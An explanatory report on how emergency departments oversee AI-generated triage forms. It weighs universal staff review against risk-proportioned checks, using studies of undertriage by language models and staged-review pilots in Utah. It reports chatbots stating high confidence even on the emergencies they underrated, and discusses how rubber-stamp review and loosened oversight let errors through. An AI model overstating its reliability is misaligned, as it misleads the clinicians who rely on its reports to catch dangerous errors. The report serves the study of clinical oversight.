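# Staff review of AI-generated triage forms in emergency care: what oversight is required and why it matters

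## How a conversational triage form is made and where staff check it

Triage means sorting patients who arrive at an emergency department by how urgently they need care. A nurse usually does it, quickly, and the result decides who goes straight to a treatment room and who waits. Some hospitals now use a conversational intake tool, which questions the patient by text or voice and turns the answers into a triage form. The form is a structured record of the main complaint, the history and the answers to risk questions, with a short summary and sometimes a suggested level of urgency. Staff then use it to help decide whom to see first. In staff review, a staff member checks the form and can correct or reject it. How much of that checking must happen before the form affects anyone's care is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what the form contains and what the reviewer can see.

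### Triage and the five urgency levels

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), a benchmark of simulated triage conversations, describes triage as working out, on incomplete information, who needs attention now and who can safely wait. The aim is not a diagnosis. At the start, the nurse may have only a brief complaint, a first set of vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation) and whatever is visible. The nurse learns much of the rest in a short interview.

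Besides considering what the patient says, the nurse checks general appearance, effort of breathing and pulse, and the colour, warmth and moisture of the skin. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), those signs alone may be enough to identify a patient who needs lifesaving treatment, and staff should not delay care for a visibly collapsing patient in order to collect a full set of vital signs.

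The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level urgency scale, with 1 the most urgent, and 94 percent of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through a fixed sequence of questions and stops at the first one that determines the patient's level.

| ESI level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | Severe allergic reaction; no response to voice |
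| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that may be a heart attack; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more kinds of resource | Abdominal pain that calls for blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, will probably need one kind of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, needs no listed resource | A repeat prescription |

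The nurse counts resources by kind, so two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. As a last step before assigning levels 3 to 5, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 percent. The nurse can also change the level while the patient waits, provided they record what changed, why they changed the level and what they did about it.

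Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Undertriage harms the patient directly, as when someone with a stroke sits in the waiting room while the time for treatment runs out. Overtriage mostly harms other patients, because it ties up staff, treatment spaces and monitors that a sicker patient needs. Zhu and colleagues cite a retrospective study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2 percent met the study's definition of mistriage. Only 3.3 percent of all visits counted as undertriage, but that is still more than 160,000 visits.

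Other measurements of human triage are less favorable. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the right ESI level 59 percent of the time, and it puts their accuracy on the high-risk question, which identifies level 2 patients, at about 43 percent. These figures are the baseline for any intake tool and for any nurse who reviews its forms.

### From the first words to the queue

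A form begins with the patient's opening words. Patients often do not clearly state their main problem, which clinicians call the chief complaint. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) notes that a person who reports dizziness may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness, and that another may ask for a test without mentioning the symptom behind the request. It cites a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and physicians disagreed about the complaint in 32.6 percent of cases, though this figure does not show who was right.

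A poor opening to the conversation can distort the rest of the triage. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in step-by-step triage, language models, the text-generating software behind current chatbots, rely too heavily on the first complaint and fail to account for later evidence.

The tool then asks follow-up questions, and tools differ in how they choose them. A fixed-flowchart tool follows a chart that clinicians wrote in advance. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from 100 American Medical Association charts for people deciding at home whether to seek care. One component uses the patient's age, sex and opening statement to pick the chart, and it picked correctly for about 85 percent of synthetic opening statements. Another assesses whether each reply is on topic, whether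 it answers the question, whether it means yes or no, and how certain it is. If the reply is unclear, the tool asks the same question again. A third component rewords the chart's next question in everyday language.

In this design, the language models handle wording and interpretation, and the chart determines which questions can be asked. A reviewer can compare the conversation with the chart to see which path it followed. The weak spot is the choice of chart, because a patient who mentions both chest pain and shortness of breath fits more than one, and the questions on a chart that isn't chosen may never be asked.

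In the other design, a language model chooses the questions. This lets it follow up an unexpected remark, but also means nobody can list beforehand everything it will ask. The model must be selective. Zhu and colleagues describe the aim of the triage interview as finding the gaps that matter and asking questions whose answers could change the urgency, while stopping well short of a complete medical history.

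*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model tool of this second kind with a hybrid that took most of its yes/no questions and its ESI level from a statistical model. On 10,030 hospital records, the language-model tool matched the level recorded by triage nurses in 57.5 percent of cases and the hybrid in 42.8 percent. When the researchers ran each of 40 cases 20 times, the hybrid gave the same level every time, while the language-model tool gave its most common answer in 85 percent of runs on average. The results show that a tool can be perfectly consistent and often wrong, which matters to reviewers who trust a tool because it is consistent. They do not settle which design is better, because the tools differed in several components and the 10,030-case test involved no conversation.

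The tool then has to fit the patient's own words into the form's fields. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (Fraile Navarro and Peleg, 2026) describes how a chatbot does this for a 41-item back-pain questionnaire, which does not involve triage. The patient talks about a topic such as sleep or work. The language model matches the reply to several items at once and stores a code for each, for instance answer 3 to question 14. The chatbot then shows the entries in traffic-light colours, with green for high confidence and red for none, and the patient can confirm or revise each one.

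Fields create a problem that free notes do not, because a symptom the patient never mentioned, such as chest pain, can be recorded as denied. Sorin and Klang would record a symptom as denied only when the patient denied it. In the simulated conversations in the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the hybrid tool's simulated patient could answer only yes or no, and any symptom absent from the hospital record became a "no". "No" made up 78 percent of all answers, and the researchers could not determine how many reflected a real denial. On a triage form, such a "no" can hide a missing entry, meaning a relevant fact that the form lacks because nobody asked, the patient never mentioned it or the summary left it out.

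From the answers the tool writes a summary for staff. Both of the tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested used the SBAR layout, a format for clinical handovers:

- Situation: what is wrong now.
- Background: relevant history, medicines and allergies.
- Assessment: what the writer thinks is going on, and how serious it is.
- Recommendation: what should happen next.

Sorin and Klang describe a hypothetical patient who comes in about a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. The situation section of this patient's form should include both complaints, and the background might mention a new medicine. The assessment might raise a severe allergic reaction, and the recommendation might be that a nurse see the patient immediately. The first two sections restate what the patient reported, so anyone with the transcript can check them. Checking the assessment and recommendation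 takes clinical knowledge because they are clinical inferences.

Some tools stop at the summary and others add an urgency level. Neither tool in the comparison by Heerschap and colleagues had access to vital signs or the patient's appearance, but the nurses whose levels served as the benchmark had both. The ESI ends with a check of vital signs, and the answer to its opening question often depends on how the patient looks. A level derived from conversation alone therefore omits parts of the ESI procedure. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in nine Shanghai emergency departments that fills part of this gap by pulling vital signs from the hospital's records. It also analyses the chief complaint and recommends one of four levels.

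The last step is placing the patient in the queue. A hospital can hold the form back until a nurse has accepted it, or it can use the suggested level to order the waiting list immediately and have nurses call patients in that order. Under the second arrangement, a nurse still sees everyone eventually, but a patient whom the tool has placed too low waits longer for the nurse who could correct the mistake.

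### Where staff can step in

Staff can first intervene during the conversation, because the tool can alert them to a red flag (a symptom or fact that points to a possible emergency) as soon as the patient mentions it. In the rash example, Sorin and Klang would have the tool alert the triage clinician to the breathlessness before asking anything more about the rash. They also want each service to specify which answers need staff attention, who receives them and how that person is notified. Patients must be able to reach staff directly, without finishing the interview or approving its summary. The alerts still depend on the tool asking the right question and understanding the reply.

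After the conversation, a reviewer can open the form before it affects the queue and correct entries or discard it. This review is normally asynchronous, meaning the reviewer was not present for the conversation and works from the record of it. The review depends heavily on how much that record includes. Sorin and Klang recommend giving reviewers a way to check an unclear phrase against the patient's own reply without reading the whole exchange. A reviewer who has only the summary can check whether it makes sense but has nothing to compare it with.

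The next check is the nurse's own assessment. In the Shanghai departments that Jiang and colleagues describe, nurses can accept, question or override the recommended level based on direct observation, clinical judgement and hospital rules, and they make the final decision. Staff may have to assess patients more than once, because patients can get worse while they wait. A tool that lets patients report new symptoms helps only if the report reaches the staff responsible for reassessing them.

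A later audit, in which staff compare stored conversations with the forms, is the slowest form of review. Fraile Navarro and Peleg recommend doing this periodically, with each entry traceable to the conversation it came from. An audit can reveal that a tool keeps omitting a certain kind of answer, and the hospital can then have it fixed. It usually comes too late for the patient whose form was wrong, though Fraile Navarro and Peleg mention an earlier questionnaire chatbot whose conversations clinicians reviewed so that they could contact patients in case of potential harm.

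People often describe any of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". The phrase covers both a department where a nurse examines every patient before the form has any effect and one where somebody reads fifty transcripts at the end of the month. Patients and regulators learn very little from it unless the hospital also says at which point the human acts and what that person can see and change there.

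### Reading a form and assessing a patient

A careful reader can spot problems within the form, such as a triage level of 4 alongside a description of crushing chest pain, conflicting dates, or an important field left blank. But reading the form won't reveal grey skin or a weak pulse that nobody recorded, or a symptom the patient was too embarrassed to type.

A nurse who assesses a patient afresh collects new evidence by looking, measuring and asking again. Sorin and Klang distinguish this assessment from the summary, which contributes information about symptoms, and say that a triage clinician must also assess the patient. UK hospitals that use eTriage, a touchscreen questionnaire completed on arrival, make the same distinction in their public information. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, for example, tells patients that a nurse or doctor will still call and assess them as normal.

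In practice, reading the form and assessing the patient can be hard to separate. A nurse who has read the form approaches the patient with a complaint, a story and perhaps a number already in mind. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can affect the nurse at the bedside as well as someone reading the form on a screen. A brief look at the patient that only confirms the form is closer to reading the form than to assessing the patient.

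### Who the reviewer is

Hospitals can assign different kinds of staff to review the form. A reception clerk can check that it belongs to the right person, that no required field is empty and that the patient was able to use the screen. A clerk can also fetch a nurse if someone looks ill. Checking the urgency level calls for different qualifications. The Emergency Nurses Association intends the ESI for nurses with both emergency and triage experience, and says that training courses only partly make up for a lack of it.

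A triage nurse can judge the triage level because they know what instability looks like and how patients with similar complaints tend to fare. But experience does not guarantee the right level. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which more experienced nurses tended to undertriage and less experienced ones to overtriage. It also warns that colleagues may press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. A nurse reviewing forms in a crowded department may face the same pressure.

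A physician can examine the assessment and recommendation further, and judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits or a rarer one should be considered. Few departments could spare a physician for every form, and in the Shanghai hospitals physicians were not routinely responsible for the initial triage decision. Physicians also differ in their judgments. Heerschap and colleagues had two critical care clinicians score the language-model tool's output on 40 cases, then had two emergency physicians do the same. On a six-point scale, the critical care clinicians averaged 5.75 and the emergency physicians 5.41. The emergency physicians were stricter mainly on clinical prudence and on how far a user could trust the tool. The gap is small, but the emergency physicians had access to the earlier scores when they gave their own, which may well have narrowed it.

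## The view that staff should check every form before it affects care

Organisations representing emergency staff broadly agree that a clinician must decide how urgently a patient needs care, whatever software suggests. This implies that a triage form should not affect a patient's place in the queue until a qualified person has checked it.

In July 2026 National Nurses United (2026), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, called on North Carolina to adopt enforceable measures so that health professionals and patients make the decisions about care. That spring the American Nurses Association (2026) had published a report of an expert meeting on AI, which listed overreliance on AI outputs and unclear liability among the main risks. According to Pennic (2026), the report's governing principle is that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. Under the *Statement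 of Principles* that the American College of Emergency Physicians (2026) published in March with other emergency medicine organisations, emergency physicians likewise keep authority over patient care decisions.

The Emergency Nurses Association's position statement, *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), comes closest to addressing triage forms. The association allows validated AI programs to support triage but holds that they cannot replace the judgment and "real-time involvement" of a competent triage clinician. That clinician should have at least a registered nurse's education, a year of emergency experience and training in triage. Neither a clerk's check nor an end-of-week review of transcripts would meet this standard.

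Neither the physicians nor the emergency nurses mention intake forms, so a rule about forms is an inference from their principles. The rule could require a nurse to open each form and accept or correct it, or to assess each patient before the form affects care. Most of the arguments below support the second, more demanding version.

### Harm that starts before anyone notices

Proehl warns that patients may deteriorate or die because a wrong urgency level delays their care. In a severe allergic reaction, even a delay of minutes matters. The error also tends to go unnoticed, because a low urgency level postpones the nurse's visit, and in the meantime a patient who is getting quieter can seem to be waiting calmly.

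Holders of this view want staff to check the form before it affects the patient's place in the queue. Staff can correct a wrong medication list at several later points, but when the triage level is wrong, the harm comes from the wait itself. Taken alone, this argument applies mainly to forms with low urgency levels, because a form marked level 1 brings staff to the patient anyway.

### What a tool cannot see

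National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* lists the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone, mood and demeanour among the signs that algorithms often miss. In diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, an emergency in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, the breath can smell of fruit. A nurse leaning over the patient may notice the smell, but the patient probably won't report it when typing on a tablet.

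The emergency nurses do not base their case on nurses being more accurate than software. Proehl calls the evidence on AI accuracy mixed and cites one study in which a program assigned urgency levels significantly more accurately than triage nurses did. Her statement also cites a review which found that software and a clinician's judgment predict better together because the combination uses more information. This is a stronger argument than claiming that nurses are more accurate, because nurses often assign the wrong level themselves. But it supports examining the patient, which a rule about reading forms would not require.

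### Questions nobody asked

A patient can correct a wrong answer on a screen but has little chance of noticing that a question is missing. Someone with a headache may not know that a nurse would have asked about neck stiffness, so both the interview and the form seem complete.

In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built cases in which a patient reveals information in stages, and scored what 11 language models told the patient to do at each stage. When the right step was to ask for more information, models given a brief safety instruction did so in only 33.5 percent of responses. They often recommended care before getting the answers they needed. An intake tool would probably do better, even without such an instruction, because hospitals deploy it to ask questions, while these models were answering members of the public. The finding still shows that fluent medical advice is not evidence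 that a model has asked the patient enough questions.

A tool's stated confidence may not help staff decide which forms to check. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to assign a level of urgency and rate their confidence in it. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6 percent of the time, including in all 23 cases where they rated an emergency too low. Staff who checked only the answers given with lower confidence would have caught none of those 23 errors.

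### Someone who answers for the decision

The professional argument for this view, separate from any legal duty, is that whoever is accountable for a patient's urgency level should set it. A licensed clinician, unlike software, can explain a decision to a family and can lose their licence over it. National Nurses United fears that hospitals will exploit this difference, leaving nurses' licences at stake for a model's errors while managers and software companies refuse liability. The physicians' statement instead calls for clinicians, vendors and institutions to share accountability.

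A hospital could require a nurse to sign every form but allow only ten seconds for each. The nurse could then be blamed for errors without having had time to check for them. This is a problem for supporters of universal review, because the union's warning about scapegoating applies as much to a badly run version of it as to having no review.

### A person the patient can reach

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that nurses on strike in New York early in 2026 carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse". Their national union had already described person-to-person care as a patient's right when it published a survey of its members in 2024. A person can notice when a patient is frightened, embarrassed or unable to follow the questions, and can change their approach.

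A hospital could give patients access to a human by staffing a desk beside the tablets, without anyone reading the forms. The need for such access is therefore only a partial argument for review. Access protects patients who realise that something has gone wrong, but patients may not realise that the tool failed to ask about a red flag.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known evidence of what an unreviewed tool can do comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine that February, reports how the tool handled 60 written scenarios. There were 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians set the correct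 advice for each scenario: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers collected 960 responses by varying details such as race, sex and reassurance from a friend.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent). All 64 responses involved two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the tool identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down. In another test, with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it undertriaged none of 128 responses. Pooling the two tests lowers the undertriage rate to 17 percent. Neither rate predicts what would happen in a waiting room, because the researchers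 chose the mix of cases.

A less-noticed result may matter more for hospitals. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a suicide-crisis banner in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal results. A nurse who heard the patient describe these thoughts would have little reason to be reassured by a normal blood count. An intake tool that draws on hospital records could conceivably fail in the same way as ChatGPT Health.

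The researchers ran the test through the public website from 9 to 11 January 2026, when the service used a version of GPT-5 mini. The task also differed from hospital intake. ChatGPT Health was advising people who had not yet sought care, so a wrong answer could keep them from seeing a clinician at all, whereas patients in an emergency department wait near staff. Those patients have already decided to seek emergency care, which is the decision ChatGPT Health got wrong, and the remaining question is who should be seen first. The researchers' prompt also ruled out clarifying questions, and asking them is an intake tool's main job.

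Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 scenarios to six newer models. On the four emergency scenarios, the rate of undertriage depended heavily on the format:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
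| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text error was advice to see a doctor soon, usually the same day, and much of it told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The scoring counted this advice as the 24-to-48-hour level. A physician who audited the scoring also doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency. These are good reasons not to treat 52 percent as a general error rate. The one-letter results are more relevant to a hospital form with a suggested level, because the form has a single box for the level. Any conditions on the advice have to go in the summary, where they help only if someone reads them.

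OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect typical use and that it continually updates the model, and the company has since moved to newer models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians found fewer missed red flags or referrals in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians. In July the company relaunched the service for US users, with GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Neither announcement includes a rerun of the Nature Medicine scenarios. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself, which was unavailable where they work. The original team plans to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

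The closest thing to a retest is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8 and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. Tools built for triage also have less alarming results. The studies in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates between 2 and 17.2 percent and reported no serious adverse events attributable to the tools. The case for checking every form can and should rest on errors that are serious, occasional and hard to predict, which the newer results still show, rather than on a tool that fails half the time.

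### ECRI's 2026 ranking

In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI, an independent patient safety nonprofit, ranks chatbot misuse first among the ten most significant health technology hazards for 2026. Patients and staff increasingly use general chatbots for health questions, although nobody has validated them for that purpose and regulators do not treat them as medical devices. The chatbots answer confidently even when the answer is unreliable. One wrongly said that an electrode could be placed over a patient's shoulder blade for electrosurgery, which could have caused burns. ECRI advises users to always verify a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source, and health systems to train clinicians and audit their tools regularly.

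Supporters of universal review can cite the advice to verify, but ECRI's ranking of chatbots as the top hazard provides little evidence about intake tools. *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, reports that ECRI tested only general chatbots and deliberately left out health products such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI also ranks hazards by how urgent its experts judge them to be, which need not match how often they cause harm. The ninth item on the list, technology introduced in ways that prompt unsafe clinical workflows, is arguably closer to the problem of an unchecked triage form.

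### When the check is only a click

The main objection to this view is that requiring staff to check forms does not make them check properly. A nurse with thirty people waiting can open a form, see a plausible summary and accept it within seconds. The form is then recorded as reviewed, and everyone who uses it later may trust it more than they would have trusted the software alone. The American Nurses Association itself lists overreliance as a risk, along with the extra mental load that poorly introduced tools place on nurses.

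Supporters of checking every form blame hurried checks on how hospitals staff their departments. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 respondents, 60 percent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Michelle Mahon, the union's assistant director of nursing practice, accused hospitals of deliberately understaffing for years and then bringing in unproven technology to solve the resulting crisis. The union has an interest in more nursing jobs, and its members are not a neutral sample. The point about time still holds, because *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a triage decision at 3 to 5 minutes, in which a nurse must combine the complaint, the vital signs and the history. The 18 Shanghai nurses interviewed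 for the paper hoped AI would lighten that work but were unsure where the tool's role ended and theirs began. One said that nurses could not use it confidently without knowing its logic.

Having time to check a form helps little if staff lack the authority to disagree with it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because of the flag, the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to move the patient to a room at once. A software suggestion becomes an order once a supervisor repeats it, and a nurse who disagrees then has to overrule a colleague as well as the software. If nurses are to make the final decision, they need to be able to change a triage level on the spot without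 being penalised.

The case for checking every form depends on how often reviewers catch errors, even when they have time and authority, which researchers have measured. Many departments would want an intake tool because they are short of nurses, which also makes them the least able to check every form properly. On this view, such a department may still use the form as notes for the nurse, but should not use it to decide the order in which patients are seen. The view's supporters seem willing to accept this consequence.

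## The view that checking should be proportioned to risk

A department with too few nurses to check every form properly could check some properly and the rest lightly. Supporters of this approach want the depth and timing of a check to depend on how much harm an error could do. They accept that staff will miss more mistakes on routine forms, but expect staff to catch more of the dangerous ones.

Suppose a nurse has an hour to check thirty forms, twenty of them routine. If every form gets equal time, each gets two minutes, which is less than the three to five minutes that Mao and colleagues report for a triage decision. The nurse also spends forty minutes on patients who mostly have sprains or need repeat prescriptions, while someone with chest pain waits. If the nurse instead reads only two of the routine forms, picked at random, those two and the ten others can get five minutes each.

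People who run health services make the same argument about whole workforces. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the Utah hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul reasonably asks whether busy dermatologists should be seeing basic acne or melanoma, though he is medical adviser to a company that sells an acne app.

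Supporters also argue that hospitals can reduce oversight as a tool proves reliable, much as they supervise experienced staff less closely than new trainees.

### How a risk-based scheme works

Applied to emergency arrivals, such a scheme might sort forms like this:

| Form | What puts it there | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | Any answer on a fixed list, such as breathlessness or suicidal thoughts, or a request for a person | A nurse goes to the patient during the conversation |
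| Urgent or uncertain | A high suggested urgency, contradictory or skipped answers, low confidence | A nurse checks the whole form before it affects the queue |
| Routine | Everything else | The form takes effect at once, and staff read a random sample |

Utah has approved a scheme with most of these parts for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the tool must hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and must agree with the tool more than 98 percent of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99 percent, which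 allows at most nine disagreements. They then check random monthly samples.

An emergency department could adopt the stages, but overall agreement would be a poor test of a triage tool. If one patient in two hundred has a dangerous condition but a mild complaint, a tool could miss every such patient and still agree with the nurses 99.5 percent of the time. The department would need a separate limit on undertriage. Nurses would also need to choose a triage level before seeing the tool's suggestion, because automation bias can inflate agreement.

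The count should probably start again for each kind of complaint, because even many correct forms about ankle injuries are weak evidence that a tool asks the right questions about headaches. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar rule in an earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic, where physicians had to verify the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug.

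A hospital also has to decide in advance what will bring back full review. Obvious triggers are a missed emergency, falling agreement, a new group of patients and a change to the underlying model. Without written triggers, oversight will tend to loosen, because reducing review saves money and restoring it requires staff whom the department may have reassigned.

Three real arrangements show parts of this approach in use. None of them is emergency department triage.

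### The AMIE study: a physician watching every conversation

AMIE is a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients used AMIE up to five days before the visit, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary.

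A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to step in if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The team also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, including the transcripts.

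The researchers had already removed much of the risk. Clinic staff had determined that none of the patients needed emergency care. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and accepted only established patients who had a single main complaint, spoke English as their primary language and used a device other than a mobile phone. Many people in an emergency waiting room would fail at least one of these conditions.

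No physician had to stop a conversation, but physicians spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. That is close to the share of emergency visits with undertriage in the large study that Zhu and colleagues cite. The patients had also been screened, so these results would be weak evidence for relaxing supervision in an emergency department.

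The researchers also changed the model during the study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but under a staged scheme a change like this should restart the count.

Live supervision takes a physician's attention for the whole conversation, so it makes sense as a first stage but little sense as a permanent arrangement. The lighter check that followed was less dependable. In 16 of the 60 returned surveys, clinicians reported having no chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment.

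### Duke's voice agent: sorting calls before a nurse hears them

Duke Cancer Institute is extending Sage, an AI voice agent for its nurse triage line, to all eight of its North Carolina locations, Hughes (2026) reported on December 3 in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Sage gathers intake information and filters out non-clinical requests. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75 to 26 percent in a pilot, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

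The argument for proportioning checks to risk is that a nurse who is rescheduling a scan cannot talk to a patient with a severe reaction to treatment. The danger is that an agent may treat an urgent call as routine. For example, a patient might call to move an appointment and mention feeling a bit hot. Fever during chemotherapy is an ESI level 2 problem, but an agent that has classified the call as scheduling may never ask about it. Yesil makes a similar point about low-grade fever and wants hospitals to track patients' outcomes and the accuracy of escalation as well as the time saved. The fall to 26 percent does not show that the agent is safe, because an agent that missed fevers would also reduce the number of calls reaching nurses.

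One remedy is to keep reassessing the caller. Infinitus (2026), a company that sells healthcare voice agents, describes a system that scores clinical severity at every exchange, so it can reclassify an administrative call as an emergency partway through. The company reports an undertriage rate of zero in real use. How much a hospital can infer from that rate depends on the number of calls and whether anyone checked those the system left as routine.

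### Utah's acne pilot: loosening review by stages

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* instead describes the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10 percent.

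The pilot limits risk by limiting its scope. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists severe acne, pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions, and reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours. The software refers patients to a physician when it is not confident enough to recommend a treatment, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm, under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

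Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah in May that the staged designs of its pilots make human review episodic instead of continuous. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, partly because patients who renew a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay. A physician the board chose now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

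The board's point about renewals also applies to triage. Routine contact gives staff a chance to notice something that nobody was looking for. A nurse who goes to ask a patient about a routine-looking form for a sore shoulder may see that the patient is sweating and grey.

A bigger difference between acne and triage is how long a mistake stays correctable. A physician who finds an unsuitable cream a week later can stop it, and the patient has probably had some redness or peeling. A triage error harms the patient during the wait, so a review afterwards would have to happen within minutes to help that patient, and it would then save little effort compared with reviewing the form beforehand.

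Utah itself may adopt a stricter definition of review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from November under which a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it, so checking a sample of outputs would not qualify.

### When the tool's own errors decide who gets checked

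A department can sort forms by risk only if it knows the risk, and much of what it knows about a new arrival may come from the tool. Suppose a man with a leaking aorta, the body's main artery, types that his back hurts. The tool asks about lifting and old injuries but not whether he fainted that morning, and it suggests level 4. Without that question, his form contains no red flag or contradiction, so it goes into the routine group. If staff read one routine form in ten, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody reads his.

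The flowchart tool that Liu and colleagues built shows how a tidy form can be wrong. In simulations, it followed the charts' steps with more than 99 percent accuracy but sometimes picked the wrong chart, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*. A patient on the wrong chart would usually get a complete, orderly interview about the wrong problem. Staff also can't depend on low confidence as a warning, because chatbots can be overconfident, as the psychiatric triage study showed.

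Records written by people can also cause a sorting rule to misclassify patients. In the Boston study, two patients got past the exclusions because the complaint in their chart did not match what they wanted to discuss, which was pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. These concerns emerged in their conversations with AMIE. A tool that keeps asking questions can therefore correct a bad first classification, as well as create one.

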